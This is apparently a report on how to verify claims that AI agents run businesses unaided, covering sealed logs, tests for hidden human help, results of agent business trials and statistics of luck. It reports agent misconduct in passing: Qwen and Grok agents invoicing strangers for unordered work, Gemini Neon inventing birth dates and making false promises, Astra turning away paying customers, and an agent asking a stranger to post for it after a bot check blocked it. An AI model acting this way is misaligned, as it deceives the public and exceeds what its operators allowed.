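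The organiser also needs to control what reaches the agent during the run. It can route all email, chat messages and web pages through one gateway that stores a dated copy of each. If the agent suddenly switches from mugs to phone cases, a reader can check what arrived just before. This catches an operator who sends advice openly, and makes disguised advice easier to find later. It misses an operator who sends advice from a stranger's address, because the gateway records only which account sent a message. The main drawback is the loss of privacy, since the organiser stores customers' names, addresses and complaints. Some websites will probably not work through the gateway.

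A stored record is useful only if nobody can edit it afterwards. The organiser can prevent unnoticed edits with a hash function, which turns any text into a short code that changes completely if a single letter changes. Each new entry in the trace (the time-stamped record of the agent's messages, tool calls and payments) gets a code that also depends on the code before it:

*h*ₙ = H(*h*ₙ₋₁, *e*ₙ)

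Here *e*ₙ is the new entry, H is the hash function and *h*ₙ is the new code. If someone later deletes entry 50, every code from there on stops matching. The agent's computer sends the latest code to an outside party every hour, so an operator who controls that computer can rewrite at most the last hour of entries undetected. Sending the code requires almost no resources and reveals none of the entries' contents.

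Sealing does not help detect events that were never recorded in the trace, or false entries. An operator could also run twenty agents, seal all twenty traces and publish only the best. To prevent this, the organiser has to register each run before it starts. The DeepMind team did something similar to sealing by emailing their solutions to First Proof's organisers 52 minutes before the deadline. The email was good evidence that they had not copied the official answers, but it did not show how they had produced their own.

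### Tests that a hidden helper would fail

If the operator keeps control of the agent, the organiser can still test it from outside. One way is to send it surprise tasks, such as an order at 3 a.m. with an awkward question in Portuguese, and see how quickly and how well it responds. The tasks have to come from accounts the operator can't recognise, or the operator can treat them as Nate allegedly treated its VIP orders.

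Surprise tasks work best against routine human labour. If people secretly handle a share *q* of the orders and the organiser sends *k* test orders at random, the chance that at least one of them reaches a person is:

1 − (1 − *q*)ᵏ

With 20 test orders, the chance that at least one reaches a person is about 88 per cent if people handle a tenth of all orders, but only 18 per cent if they handle a hundredth. The organiser also has to recognise that a person replied, for instance because the reply came too slowly. Surprise tasks like these would almost certainly miss a helper who makes one decision a month about what to sell. They also take up the agent's time, and the organiser has to exclude the test orders from the agent's revenue.

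Poe's argument suggests testing for those rare decisions by running a copy of the agent without the operator, as in the agent-alone shop. The organiser doesn't need to know what kind of help to look for, because losing any help that mattered should lower the copy's performance.

Performance can also drop by chance or because the market has changed, so a single repeat is weak evidence unless the agent fails as completely as the Turk did without Schlumberger. Each further repeat costs about as much as another trial. The test also can't detect human work done before the start, because the copy comes with the same instructions.

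A much easier check is to compare the agent's activity with the operator's waking hours. Suppose the operator is awake for 16 hours a day and the agent works around the clock. If the operator plays no part, about two-thirds of the agent's price changes should fall within those 16 hours. The probability that at least 27 out of 30 would then do so is about 1 in 300, assuming that the changes are independent and equally likely at any hour.

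That assumption is often wrong, because customers in the same country sleep at the same time as the operator, and a sensible agent may change its prices when people are shopping. The organiser should look at work that doesn't depend on customers, such as rewriting the scaffold's notes. The check would also miss helpers who work in shifts or in other time zones, and messages that an operator schedules for the night. It needs only time stamps and the operator's honest account of when they sleep, so it is an easy way to decide which entries to investigate, but it shouldn't disqualify anyone by itself.

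### Penalties for false declarations

An organiser can also make operators sign a statement about human help and punish those who lie. DARPA made the winner of its desert race certify that it had followed the rules. A signed statement covers help that no technical check can detect, such as advice given in a private conversation. It also means that evidence from employees or former friends can lead to a penalty, which may encourage them to come forward.

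The penalty has to be large if detection is unlikely. Suppose the prize is $1 million and the organiser catches one cheat in ten. A cheat who would otherwise win nothing has a 90 per cent chance of keeping the $1 million. Someone who cares only about money will therefore cheat unless the penalty exceeds $9 million on top of the lost prize. Few organisers could collect that much, so they have to improve detection as well.

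Vague declarations are hard to punish because "limited human supervision" could describe two prompts or two hundred. Operators should instead have to state on the form who had access to the agent, what they sent it, how many runs took place and who chose which one to enter. Penalties may also deter honest operators if forgetting to mention a password reset could count as fraud.

When other checks miss undeclared human work, legal action is slow to follow. In Nate's case, almost three years passed between the news article and the charges. Quinn Emanuel describes it as the first case over false claims about AI to head towards trial rather than settle, so nobody yet knows how courts will treat less blatant claims.

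### What a complete trace leaves out

Several projects publish records of what their agents did, but some records are stronger evidence than others. On Running Unattended's website *A business with nobody at the desk*, an AI reports on its attempt to turn $100 into $10,000 of revenue in 60 days. A human set up the accounts and then, according to the site, "stepped back". The AI writes the summaries that make up the public log, so if the business reached its target, readers would have to trust that the human had not helped after the setup.

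Bottleneck Labs did much better in its trial of seven agents by publishing full traces of their messages, tool calls and reasoning. The agents took in only $5, which one of them had paid itself, and Bottleneck Labs did not count it as revenue. But the agents made 27,053 tool calls in three days, and a person checking one a minute would need about 450 hours.

But even the full trace would show only what the agents received, not who was behind it. If a friend of the operator had paid the $5, the trace would have shown a sale to a customer. If an agent searches for product ideas, finds a blog post recommending phone cases for students, and starts selling them, the trace contains the page's address, its text and the time, but not whether the operator wrote the post the night before. An agent that read Moltbook while the database was open could have logged every post perfectly, and the log would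 still have listed an agent as the author of posts that a person had typed.

When a page seems to have influenced a big decision, the organiser can check when it first appeared and whether anyone else links to it. The organiser can also restart a copy of the agent from just before the decision, remove the page and see what the copy does over, say, twenty attempts. If the copy still chooses phone cases most of the time, the page probably mattered little, but if it almost never does, the page mattered a great deal. That influence alone doesn't prove cheating, because human shopkeepers get ideas from blogs too. The organiser would still have to find out who wrote the page and whether they meant it for this agent.

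## AI agents running businesses: set-ups and financial results

Few agents have made a profit in practice, so the question of who really earned it has rarely come up. Results depend heavily on the setting. In simulations, the best agents multiply their starting money many times. Results are mixed in sheltered runs, which are trials of real businesses where the customers or hosts know about the experiment and the organiser provides support. In open-market runs, agents have to find customers among the general public, and no agent made a profit in the runs that Bottleneck Labs and Andon Labs held in 2026.

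### A simulated vending machine

Andon Labs, a company that studies AI agents by having them run businesses, built a simulation called Vending-Bench in 2024. The models of the time could barely carry out a sequence of actions. *Andon Labs が Pion を公開した理由* (technews, 2026) reports that one of them, Claude Sonnet 3.5, tried to contact the FBI after becoming convinced that someone had hacked its bank account.

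In *Vending-Bench 2*, the current and harder version of Andon Labs' benchmark, an agent starts with $500 and has one simulated year to earn as much as it can from a vending machine in San Francisco. It searches the web for suppliers, negotiates with them by email, stocks the machine and sets the prices. Simulated customers buy more or less depending on the price, season, day of the week and weather. Suppliers may overcharge, deliver late or go out of business, and customers may demand refunds. The machine's location costs $2 a day, so an agent that did nothing would run out of money after 250 days. According to its instructions, the agent will get no help, and only its bank balance at the end of the year counts.

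Andon Labs runs each model five times and publishes the average. These models led in September 2026:

| Model | Average final balance | Multiple of starting money |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-6 Astra | $15,515 | 31 |
| Claude Opus 5 | $11,182 | 22 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | $10,937 | 22 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | $9,619 | 19 |
| Grok 4.6 | $9,047 | 18 |

The best agents kept using their tools at a steady rate all year and found good prices by haggling or switching suppliers. All five beat the tenfold return in Suleyman's test. But a single vending machine can sell only a limited amount, so an agent that turned $500 into $15,000 couldn't necessarily turn $100,000 into $3 million.

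In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 became the first model to beat the human baseline on the original Vending-Bench, technews reports. For the new version, Andon Labs estimates that a strong human strategy could reach about $63,000 in a year, according to Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2*. GPT-6 Astra earns about a quarter of that amount.

Nobody helps the agent during a simulated run, so the balance is a clean measure of what the model and its scaffold can do together. However, Andon Labs had already made some business decisions by choosing vending as the trade and picking the spot for the machine. It also supplied tools for notes and reminders.

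### The shop in Anthropic's lunchroom

In spring 2025, Anthropic and Andon Labs began Project Vend, which put a version of Claude Sonnet 3.7 in charge of a real vending business, a small shop in the lunchroom of Anthropic's San Francisco office. The agent, called Claudius, could search the web, keep notes, change prices and talk to customers over Slack. Its instructions were to make a profit by stocking popular products. Over about a month, the value of the business fell from about $1,000 to under $800. Anthropic reports that employees amused themselves by talking the agent into selling tungsten cubes and other goods far below cost.

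People did much of the work. Andon Labs' staff restocked the shop for an hourly fee, and the agent could ask them questions for free. They also acted as the agent's wholesaler without telling it, so every purchase passed through a person who could have questioned or refused it, as an approver could.

Andon Labs' staff also intervened at its later shops. Andon Labs' *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) states that none of the company's agents had made a meaningful profit "despite regular intervention". The agents handled small tasks well but planned badly, and they regularly put pleasing a customer ahead of making money. If the interventions mostly stopped bad deals, the agents would have lost even more without them.

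For phase two of Project Vend, Anthropic and Andon Labs switched Claudius to Claude Sonnet 4 and later Sonnet 4.5. They gave it better tools for tracking stock and customers, made it check costs and delivery times before quoting a price, and added a second agent to act as its chief executive. The business expanded to New York and London, and loss-making weeks became rare. According to technews's summary of Andon Labs' experience, the best models could run real vending machines at a profit by late 2025.

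The model and the scaffold changed together, so nobody can tell how much of the improvement came from the model. Checking an item's cost before quoting a price is ordinary business sense, but here people wrote it into the procedure.

Customers who know about an experiment can also distort its results. They may raise sales by buying a snack because an AI is selling it, or cause losses by tricking the AI for fun. Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026) reports that a similar machine went bankrupt after reporters at *The Wall Street Journal* manipulated the agent into giving away its whole stock. Few ordinary shops have customers so determined to ruin them, so a loss in a sheltered run doesn't always mean the agent would fail elsewhere.

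### A shop and a café with rent to pay

In April 2026, Andon Labs put one agent in charge of Andon Market, a shop in San Francisco, and another in charge of a café in Stockholm. Both businesses serve the general public, so they are less sheltered than an office vending machine, though Andon Labs still supports them.

Andon Labs' businesses in San Francisco and Stockholm were both losing money in September 2026. technews gives high rent and the wages of human staff as two of the reasons. According to Slashdot, the news site SFGate visited the San Francisco shop that month and found no customers and a business losing money fast. A single visit is weak evidence of how much a shop sells, but it is consistent with Andon Labs' own account. ZenML's *Real-World AI Agent Deployment and Long-Horizon Behavioral Evaluation* (2026) reports that Google's Gemini lost $6,000 in Stockholm before a GPT model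 from OpenAI took over. Andon Labs reports that the businesses have run more sensibly with each better model, and it expects them to turn a profit eventually.

The staff do the physical work, and their wages appear in the accounts as a cost. Their judgement is harder to account for. A barista who talks to customers all day has a good idea of what sells, and if the agent asks for the barista's opinion and follows it, the barista is doing part of the management.

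### One app, $350 and 24 hours

*We Gave GPT 5.6 Sol a Real Business* describes a trial in which an agent that Bottleneck Labs named Saul took over an existing business, a simple iPhone app called GutCheck that was in the App Store and had 61 users. Saul had 24 hours, a Mac mini with administrator rights, an email address and unlimited use of the model. It also had $250 in a bank account and a virtual Visa card with $100 on it. The prompt was "Grow this business as much as possible, now."

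A day later, the app had 66 users and no new revenue, and Saul had $250.50 left. The missing $99.50 matches the price of a campaign in which Saul paid people on a user-testing service to try the app and buy it.

Bottleneck Labs reported a loss of $447 in its headline, which is $347.50 more than the cash Saul spent. The difference is most likely the cost of running the model, because Bottleneck Labs calculated the headline loss of its next trial by adding the computing bill to the agents' spending. Saul's model processed 320.7 million tokens (fragments of words) of input, so the bill would be about $1.08 per million input tokens. Including this cost makes sense, since a shop with a human manager would have to deduct the manager's pay, but readers can't compare the $447 with a loss that excludes computing.

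Saul spent most of the day looking for a way to reach customers. It couldn't get a post onto Reddit or Product Hunt, a site where people announce new products, and login errors kept it from advertising through Apple or Meta. It also had trouble paying for the testing campaign. The bank's system for issuing cards was broken, which Bottleneck Labs admits it should have caught in testing. The login for the Visa card had expired, and when Saul logged in again, it used the wrong email address and found an empty wallet. Saul lost another three hours when the Chrome browser used up the Mac's memory and crashed the computer.

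The agent is not to blame for all of these problems. A broken card system is not evidence about whether an AI can run a business, but failing to notice that a browser has used up all the memory is relevant, because a human manager would have closed some windows.

Saul also got help from a stranger, Jeffrey Roberts, who founded a support group for people with irritable bowel syndrome. Saul wrote to ask whether it could mention the app on the group's forum, and Roberts agreed. When the site's bot check blocked Saul, it asked Roberts to write the post himself, and he agreed to that too. Saul had found and persuaded Roberts without the operator's involvement, so the agent would have deserved credit for any customers he brought in.

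### Seven agents with $300 each

For its second trial, Bottleneck Labs extended the time to 72 hours and let the agents choose their own businesses. Each agent had an unlocked Mac mini, $300 in a bank account, an email address, Stripe for taking payments, a search engine and a browser that could get past CAPTCHAs. The prompt was again a single sentence: "Make as much money as you can, starting now."

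At least three agents picked services they could deliver from a computer. Alibaba's Qwen 3.8 sold reviews of software projects on GitHub, Grok 4.5 rewrote job-seekers' CVs, and GPT-5.6 Sol offered to repair a company's web page within 48 hours. Almost all the agents then spent most of their time asleep, meaning they set a timer and did nothing until it ran out. One of them, Muse, slept for more than 40 hours in a row.

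The seven agents started with a total of $2,100 and ended with $1,740.20, having spent about $360 and earned nothing from customers. Running the models cost roughly another $2,800, so the average agent used about $51 of its own money and $400 of computing.

Few people saw these businesses, which makes their lack of revenue less surprising. Their paid advertisements were shown 76 times in total, and 11 real people visited their sites. If one visitor in 25 bought something, a reasonable rate for an online shop, 11 visitors would produce less than half a sale on average across all seven businesses. The agents had put their effort into unsolicited email instead, and some sent invoices to strangers.

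Bottleneck Labs halted the Qwen and Grok runs when it learned what the agents were doing. Stopping the runs protected the public but did not improve the agents' results.

### Make Me a Million-Bench

In its December 2026 trial, Andon Labs gave each model five attempts and much clearer rules. Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4 Neon each started five businesses with $1,000 apiece. The agents had to come up with the business ideas themselves, and Andon Labs ranked the models by profit.

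*AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours* (Faisal, 2026) describes 15 businesses that opened on 30 November and ran for 77 hours on Pion, Andon Labs' platform for companies run by AI agents. Each business had a US bank account, a debit card, Stripe, web hosting, a browser and email, and its agent could start other agents to share the work. The agents had to offer easy refunds, deliver orders within 24 hours, and sell something that a customer couldn't get just by asking a chatbot. They could not contact strangers to sell to them.

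These rules greatly narrowed the choice of business. An agent that has to deliver within a day can hardly have a new product manufactured and shipped, which was the main task in Suleyman's 2023 test. The rule about chatbots excluded much of what a language model can produce most easily. Because the agents couldn't send the kind of email that Bottleneck Labs' agents had relied on, they had to advertise, and all 12 sales came through Google Ads.

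In the results below, spending is the revenue plus the loss.

| | GPT-6.2 Astra | Claude Fable 5.2 | Gemini 4 Neon |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sales | 0 | 11 | 1 |
| Revenue | $0 | $698 | $128 |
| Spending | $447 | $1,711 | $1,410 |
| Total loss | $447 | $1,013 | $1,282 |
| Average loss per business | $89 | $203 | $256 |
| Smallest loss | $18 | $95 | $130 |
| Largest loss | $254 | $503 | $311 |

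Astra came first without selling anything, because it spent the least. It spent only $65 per business on advertising, and it interpreted the 24-hour rule so strictly that it turned paying customers away. 新智元's *AI开15家真公司77小时12单无一盈利* (2026) reports Andon Labs' explanation that Astra had concluded, more from pessimism than from data, that doing nothing would be most profitable.

Fable made sales in four of its five businesses. Rescheck Desk took in $316 by selling builders four reports for energy-code permits. Same Day Funeral Programs took in $338 from two orders, the highest revenue of all 15 businesses, but it also made the largest loss. It must have spent about $840 to win and fulfil those orders. Santa Picked Up had four customers and Translated by Tomorrow had one, and these five customers paid about $44 in total. Neon made one sale, for $128, through a business called ClearLoad, which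 lost $265.

The 15 businesses took in $826 and lost $2,742, so they spent about $3,570 of their $15,000. A shortage of capital can't explain the losses, because the agents left more than three-quarters of the money unspent. At these prices, more advertising would probably have increased the losses.

The figures also leave out computing costs. If these were $400 per business, the average in Bottleneck Labs' trial, the average loss across all 15 businesses would rise from $183 to $583. This is only a rough estimate, because the models were different and Bottleneck Labs' agents slept so much.

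Andon Labs concludes that frontier models can't yet run a profitable business on their own but are getting close. Fable's results partly support this. Faisal reports that 1.7 per cent of the clicks on Fable's advertisements led to a purchase, against about 4 per cent for a typical business run by people. Fable made 11 sales, which implies about 650 clicks. At 4 per cent, those clicks would have produced 26 sales, worth about $1,640 at Fable's average price of $63. Fable spent $1,711, so it would still have lost about $14 per business, plus the cost of fulfilling 15 more orders.

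However, 4 per cent was a lot to expect from a website that had been open for only three days, because the typical human-run business has been open for longer and has some reviews. Fable was perhaps close to breaking even on advertising, but to run a profitable company it would also have had to cover its computing costs.

### What help the 15 businesses had

Faisal reports that the trial allowed no human help, but also that Astra filed 21 requests for human help and that Neon completed tasks that the other two models "sent to a human". Faisal does not identify this human or say whether they did what the agents asked.

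The requests probably concerned formalities, at least in part. Astra refused to accept websites' terms of service on a business's behalf, and somebody has to accept them before the business can use the site. Fable refused to invent a date of birth for a sign-up form that required one, calling it "a false statement about identity". A person could have dealt with either problem without making any business decisions. If that is all the human did, "no human help" meant no help with running the business. That rule is sensible, but Andon Labs could have worded it better.

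The 21 requests, spread over five businesses and 77 hours, average one every 18 hours per business. That isn't many, but their importance depends on the answers. Every sale came through Google Ads, so if a person completed the sign-up for one of Fable's advertising accounts, a few minutes of human work made all of that business's sales possible. If nobody answered Astra, its lack of sales may have come partly from a refusal to click "I agree". No business made a profit, so hidden help can't have turned a failure into a success, but it could have affected how the three models compare.

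Neon got through two sign-up forms by entering made-up birth dates, much as the agent in the App Store experiment invented a phone number. It also promised customers things it didn't yet have. Yet it would look the most autonomous on a simple count of requests. An organiser can avoid rewarding this behaviour by treating an invented identity detail as a breach of the rules.

### Why simulated profits have not carried over

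The most direct comparison is GPT-5.6 Sol, which has run a business in both settings. It turned $500 into $9,619 on average in Vending-Bench 2, but earned no revenue in either of Bottleneck Labs' trials.

Part of the gap comes from the length of the runs. A profit of $9,119 over a year is about $25 a day, so three average days would yield only about $75. The first three days are worse than average, since the agent must find a supplier and wait for a delivery before it can sell anything. Many sound businesses would fail a three-day test because they wouldn't yet have earned back their first advertising bill. But some losses have lasted much longer. By September 2026, agents had been running the San Francisco shop and the Stockholm café for about five months.

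The bigger difference is probably that the simulation supplies the customers. They come to the machine and buy if the price is acceptable, so the agent never has to make anyone aware that the machine exists. The open-market agents had to make people aware of their businesses, and most failed at this.

| Trial | Who chose the kind of business | Where customers came from | Financial result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
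| Vending-Bench 2 | Organiser | Simulated demand at the machine | Large profits for the best models |
| Office vending machines | Organiser | People in the building | Losses at first, profits by late 2025 |
| Shop and café | Organiser | People in the neighbourhood | Losses |
| Bottleneck Labs, 24 hours | Organiser | The agent had to find them | No new revenue |
| Bottleneck Labs, 72 hours | Agent | The agent had to find them | No revenue |
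| Make Me a Million-Bench | Agent | The agent had to find them | 12 sales, no profits |

The office vending machines are the most useful case here because they were real and eventually made money. A good enough agent could evidently make a profit with real suppliers, payments and customers once people had chosen the business and placed it near buyers. The shop and the café had a location too, but they also had to cover rent and wages, whereas the simulated machine's only fixed cost is $2 a day. The comparison suggests that finding customers is the hard part, but it isn't conclusive because the trials used different models and different amounts of staff support.

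Agents in the open market also learn much less from their customers. In a simulated year, an agent can change a price, watch the sales for a week and change it again. Ten of the 15 businesses in Make Me a Million-Bench made no sales, and an agent with no sales can't easily tell whether the price is too high, the advertisement is bad or nobody wants the product. With almost no data to go on, Saul changed GutCheck's price six times in its last 12 hours and ended by giving the app away.

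Access is also easier in the simulation, where emails reach the supplier, payments go through and no form requires a date of birth. Many real websites try to block automated visitors, and an agent can lose a day to them, as Saul did. Letting people clear these obstacles, as Kapoor and colleagues do, would make the test a better measure of an agent's business sense but a worse measure of whether it could support itself without human help.

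To test how much choosing a business and finding customers matter, an organiser could give half of the agents an online shop with steady visitors and let the other half start from nothing. Bottleneck Labs came close to the first condition with GutCheck, but 61 users were too few to produce a steady income, and the broken payment card also caused problems. If the agents with an established shop made money and the others did not, the people who found the product and the customers would deserve much of the credit for the profit.

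## What a profit figure shows, and how much of it is luck

If an agent finishes a run with a profit and the trace shows that nobody helped it, it may have run its business well. But the accounts may also leave out its largest costs, or it may have made one lucky bet. An organiser can settle the accounting by defining profit before the run. Luck is harder to rule out, and doing so usually takes more than one run.

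### What to subtract

Revenue is the money that customers have paid, less refunds. Profit is revenue minus what the agent spent on the business, for example on stock and advertising. This leaves out the computing that ran the model and the time of the people who helped, so a full account has to subtract both:

full-cost profit = revenue − business spending − computing − (human hours × hourly wage)

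In Bottleneck Labs' trial of seven agents, the computing cost far more than anything the agents bought:

| What the accounts include | Result for all seven agents |
| --- | --- |
| Revenue | $0 |
| Profit | −$360 |
| Profit after computing | −$3,160 |
| Profit after computing and 40 hours of staff time at $50 an hour | −$5,160 |

The 40 hours are only an illustration, but somebody had to set up seven computers and seven bank accounts.

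The agents' tool calls cost about 10 cents each in computing. One agent, Qwen, charged at least $49 for a review of a software project, so one sale at its lowest price would have covered about 470 calls. The average agent made almost 3,900 calls and would have needed ten sales at $49 to cover its computing and other spending.

Revenue must also include only money received. Qwen and Grok billed strangers $12,431 for work that nobody had ordered. If Bottleneck Labs had counted those invoices as revenue, it could have reported a profit of more than $9,000 after computing costs. Money received may also have to be returned, because customers can dispute a card payment for weeks or months. An organiser should therefore keep the accounts open for a while after a 72-hour run before announcing a profit.

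Qu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Sovereign Agent*, ask when an agent could pay for its own operation. Their condition is:

E[*R*] ≥ *C*(inference) + *C*(tools) + *C*(cloud) + *C*(transactions) + *C*(retries)

E[*R*] is the agent's expected revenue over a period such as a week. The costs cover running the model, using outside tools, renting computers, making payments, and repeating failed work. The condition has no term for wages because Qu and colleagues describe an agent that needs no continuing human help. If volunteers do part of the work for free, an agent can meet the condition without being able to support itself.

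One agent reportedly published more than 2,000 blog posts and earned about $200 in a week. That is roughly 10 cents a post, so it made a profit only if each post cost less than that to write and publish. Qu and colleagues complain that benchmarks rarely measure revenue and operating costs together.

Their condition also concerns expected revenue, the average over many possible weeks. One profitable week is weak evidence that an agent meets it.

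### A gambler's chance of passing Suleyman's test

Suleyman's test asks for a tenfold return on $100,000. Consider a player who makes only fair bets, which neither gain nor lose money on average, and who stops on reaching either $1 million or zero. Fair bets leave the average balance unchanged, so the player's average final balance is still $100,000. If *p* is the chance of finishing with $1 million, then:

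*p* × $1,000,000 + (1 − *p*) × $0 = $100,000

So *p* is 1/10, whether the player stakes everything on a single bet at nine to one or makes thousands of small bets.

At fair or worse odds, no betting strategy gives a player more than a 1/10 chance of turning $100,000 into $1 million. The average final balance is at most $100,000. If more than a tenth of players finished with $1 million, their balances alone would push the average above that, and no one can finish below zero to offset them. This assumes that players can't borrow. A trader who borrows heavily and leaves the lender with the losses can do better than 1/10, so the organiser should ban borrowing or make sure someone counts the debt.

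Slightly unfair odds barely reduce the chance of reaching $1 million. A European roulette wheel has 37 numbers and pays 35 to 1 on a single number, which gives the casino an edge of 2.7 per cent. Suppose a player bets on one number each spin, staking just enough to reach $1 million with a win, or all their remaining money if they can't cover that stake. If they continue until they reach $1 million or run out of money, they succeed about 9.7 per cent of the time.

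A one-in-ten chance is small for one entrant but not for a whole contest. If 20 entrants gamble independently, the chance that at least one of them reaches $1 million is:

1 − 0.9²⁰ ≈ 0.88

The public would probably hear about the winner and not the other 19. Truth Terminal's success with a joke cryptocurrency is also hard to interpret without knowing how many similar agents promoted a coin and failed.

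Knowing how many entrants lost helps us judge whether the winners were just lucky. If 20 entrants gambled independently, each with a 10 per cent chance of winning, we should expect two winners, and there would be only about a 4 per cent chance of five or more. Five winners would therefore be fairly good evidence that some entrants had done more than gamble. But if all 20 had bought the same cryptocurrency, they would win or lose together, and even 20 winners could reflect one lucky bet.

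### Rules that would stop a gambler

An organiser can require an agent to succeed more than once, starting each attempt with a fresh $100,000. The table compares gamblers with a skilled agent that succeeds in 60 per cent of attempts, assuming the attempts are independent.

| Required result | One gambler passes | At least one of 20 gamblers passes | The skilled agent passes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
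| One win | 10% | 88% | 60% |
| Two wins in a row | 1% | 18% | 36% |
| Three wins in a row | 0.1% | 2% | 22% |
| Five wins in ten attempts | 0.16% | 3% | 83% |

Requiring three wins in a row eliminates nearly all the gamblers, but it fails the skilled agent almost four times in five. Requiring five wins in ten attempts works much better, though it is expensive. The attempts also have to be in different markets or at different times. Otherwise an operator could have ten copies of an agent buy the same coin, with a 1/10 chance that all ten would win together.

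A win is also weaker evidence of skill when skilled agents are rare. Suppose that one entrant in 20 is skilled and the rest gamble as well as they can. After one win, the chance that the winner is skilled is 24 per cent. It rises to 65 per cent after a second win in a row and to 92 per cent after a third.

The organiser could instead limit risk by removing any agent whose balance falls to a floor, *f*. A gambler who stops at either the floor or $1 million then succeeds with probability:

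*p* = ($100,000 − *f*) / ($1,000,000 − *f*)

With a floor of $50,000, this is 1/19, and with a floor of $80,000 it is 1/46. The rule also has to ban any bet that could take the balance below the floor, because otherwise the gambler could bet everything on one long shot.

A high floor would also hurt honest businesses, since a shop has to buy stock before it can sell any. An agent that spent $60,000 on stock would fail under the $50,000 floor. The organiser could value unsold stock at cost, but then an agent could put most of its money into one fad toy, and the gamble wouldn't show up in the balance until the toys failed to sell.

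Limiting the size of bets works only if there is also a deadline. An agent that may make one even-money bet of $5,000 a day for 90 days can't get past $550,000, however lucky it is. Without a deadline, a gambler who kept making small fair bets would still have a one-in-ten chance of reaching the target.

Suleyman's 2023 wording ruled out casinos and most financial bets by requiring a retail business. Ordering a large stock of an untested product is still a gamble, but the one-in-ten limit doesn't apply to a good shopkeeper, because a good shopkeeper's bets make money on average. The test is meant to detect the ability to make such bets.

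### Was first place in Make Me a Million-Bench luck?

Andon Labs ranked the three models in Make Me a Million-Bench by average profit, and that ranking could be luck. These are the results behind it:

| Model | Results of its five businesses | Average | Standard deviation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | −$18, −$30, −$64, −$81, −$254 | −$89 | $95 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | −$95, −$104, −$134, −$177, −$503 | −$203 | $171 |
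| Gemini 4 Neon | −$130, −$265, −$273, −$303, −$311 | −$256 | $73 |

The standard deviation, *s*, measures how much one model's businesses differ from each other. From it we can work out the standard error of the gap between two models, which is roughly how far the gap would typically move by chance if Andon Labs repeated the trial:

standard error = √(*s*₁²/5 + *s*₂²/5)

Astra's average profit is $113 higher than Fable's, and the standard error of that gap is about $88. If we treat chance variation in the averages as a bell curve (the normal approximation), the 95 per cent range for the true gap runs from about −$58 to $285, so Fable could be the better of the two. Much of Astra's lead comes from one Fable business, Same Day Funeral Programs, which lost $503. Without it, the gap would be $38.

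The gap between Astra and Neon is $167, which is 3.1 times its standard error of about $54, so chance is an unlikely explanation.

The normal approximation is unreliable with only five businesses per model, but comparing the businesses in pairs avoids it. Astra's business lost less in 24 of the 25 possible pairings with a Neon business. If the model made no difference, a split at least that lopsided, in either direction, would happen about once in 63 trials. Three models make three comparisons, and the chance that at least one would show such a split is at most about one in 20. Astra probably did lose less than Neon, but the evidence isn't overwhelming.

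To compare Astra and Fable properly, Andon Labs would need more businesses. The number per model, *n*, needed for an 80 per cent chance of detecting a true gap of *d* at the usual 5 per cent significance level is approximately:

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (*s*₁² + *s*₂²) / *d*²

For a gap of $113, this gives about 24 businesses per model, or 72 for all three. If each business lost the average $183 and used perhaps $400 of computing, the whole trial would cost around $42,000. If the true gap were half as large, the trial would need about four times as many businesses.

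These calculations treat the 15 results as independent, but all the businesses ran at the same time. They started on Cyber Monday, when many shops compete for advertising space. If this competition made advertisements expensive, it would have hurt Fable more than Astra, which bought few. To fix this, Andon Labs would have to spread the businesses over several weeks, not just run more of them in the same three days.

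Profits can also be far more uneven than these 15 results. If a model's businesses usually lost $200 but made $20,000 one time in 50, the model would earn about $200 per business on average. Yet 90 per cent of five-business trials would include no big success, and the model would appear to lose money. The formula above would badly underestimate how many businesses are needed to test such a model.

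All 15 businesses lost money, so an agent that did nothing would have beaten them with a profit of $0. Even a very large trial could show only that Astra loses less money than Fable. Showing that Astra is better at business would require different evidence.

### Trading contests

Trading avoids many of the obstacles that stopped the business agents, because a trader doesn't have to find customers or deliver anything. Nof1's *Exploring the Limits of Large Language Models as Quant Traders* introduces Alpha Arena, a series of contests in which the start-up gives language models real money to trade with minimal guidance. Live trading also prevents the hindsight that affects tests on old prices. As ThinkAdvisor (2026) explains, a model asked how it would have traded in March 2020 has already been trained on what happened that month.

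The first season began on 18 October 2025 and lasted 17 days, according to Sina's *把AI大模型放到真实金融交易市场，Alpha Arena的两季实验测试出了什么？* (2026). Six models each had $10,000 to trade perpetual futures, contracts that let a trader bet on the price of a cryptocurrency without owning it. They could borrow to bet up to 20 times their stake, and at that limit a 5 per cent move against the bet would wipe out the stake. All six received the same instructions and market data but no news, and Nof1 banned human intervention.

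| Model | Return | Final balance in a separate report |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3-Max | +22.3% | $12,231 |
| DeepSeek v3.1 | +4.9% | $10,489 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | −30.8% | $5,799 |
| Grok 4 | −45.3% | $4,208 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | −56.7% | $5,445 |
| GPT-5 | −62.7% | $4,126 |

The returns come from Sina and the balances from ForkLog's *Four Out of Six AI Models Suffer Losses in Trading Tournament*, which cites Nof1's founder, Jay Azhang. The two sources agree on the two winners but not on the losers. Claude lost 31 per cent by one account and 42 per cent by the other, and Grok and Gemini swap places. Protos' *LLM crypto trading contest finds LLMs can’t trade crypto* also puts GPT-5's loss at 63 per cent. The figures might differ because they were taken a few hours apart, since heavily leveraged positions change value quickly. An organiser should set the exact closing time and the method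 for valuing open positions in advance.

Qwen's 22 per cent gain is weak evidence of skill. By the same argument as before, a gambler making fair bets can have a 10,000/12,232 chance, or about 82 per cent, of turning $10,000 into $12,232 before going broke. Small gains are much easier to get by luck than tenfold ones. The season also had no baseline, and Sina points out that nobody compared the models with holding Bitcoin over the same 17 days.

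Investors often judge a trader by the Sharpe ratio, the average yearly return above that of a safe investment, divided by the standard deviation of yearly returns. If returns are independent over time, the record needed before the average is two standard errors above zero is:

years needed = (2 / Sharpe ratio)²

A trader with a Sharpe ratio of 1, which is good for an investment fund, needs four years of results to show that their profit came from skill rather than luck. A 17-day season of Alpha Arena would be long enough only for an extraordinarily good trader, with a ratio above 9.

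Nof1 then ran four contests at once, starting on 20 November 2025. Eight models traded tokens linked to US technology shares for about two weeks, with $10,000 per model in each contest. One contest had no special rules, another required strict limits on losses, a third showed the models their rivals' results, and the fourth allowed the most borrowing. Six of the 32 results were profitable, and the combined $320,000 lost about a third of its value.

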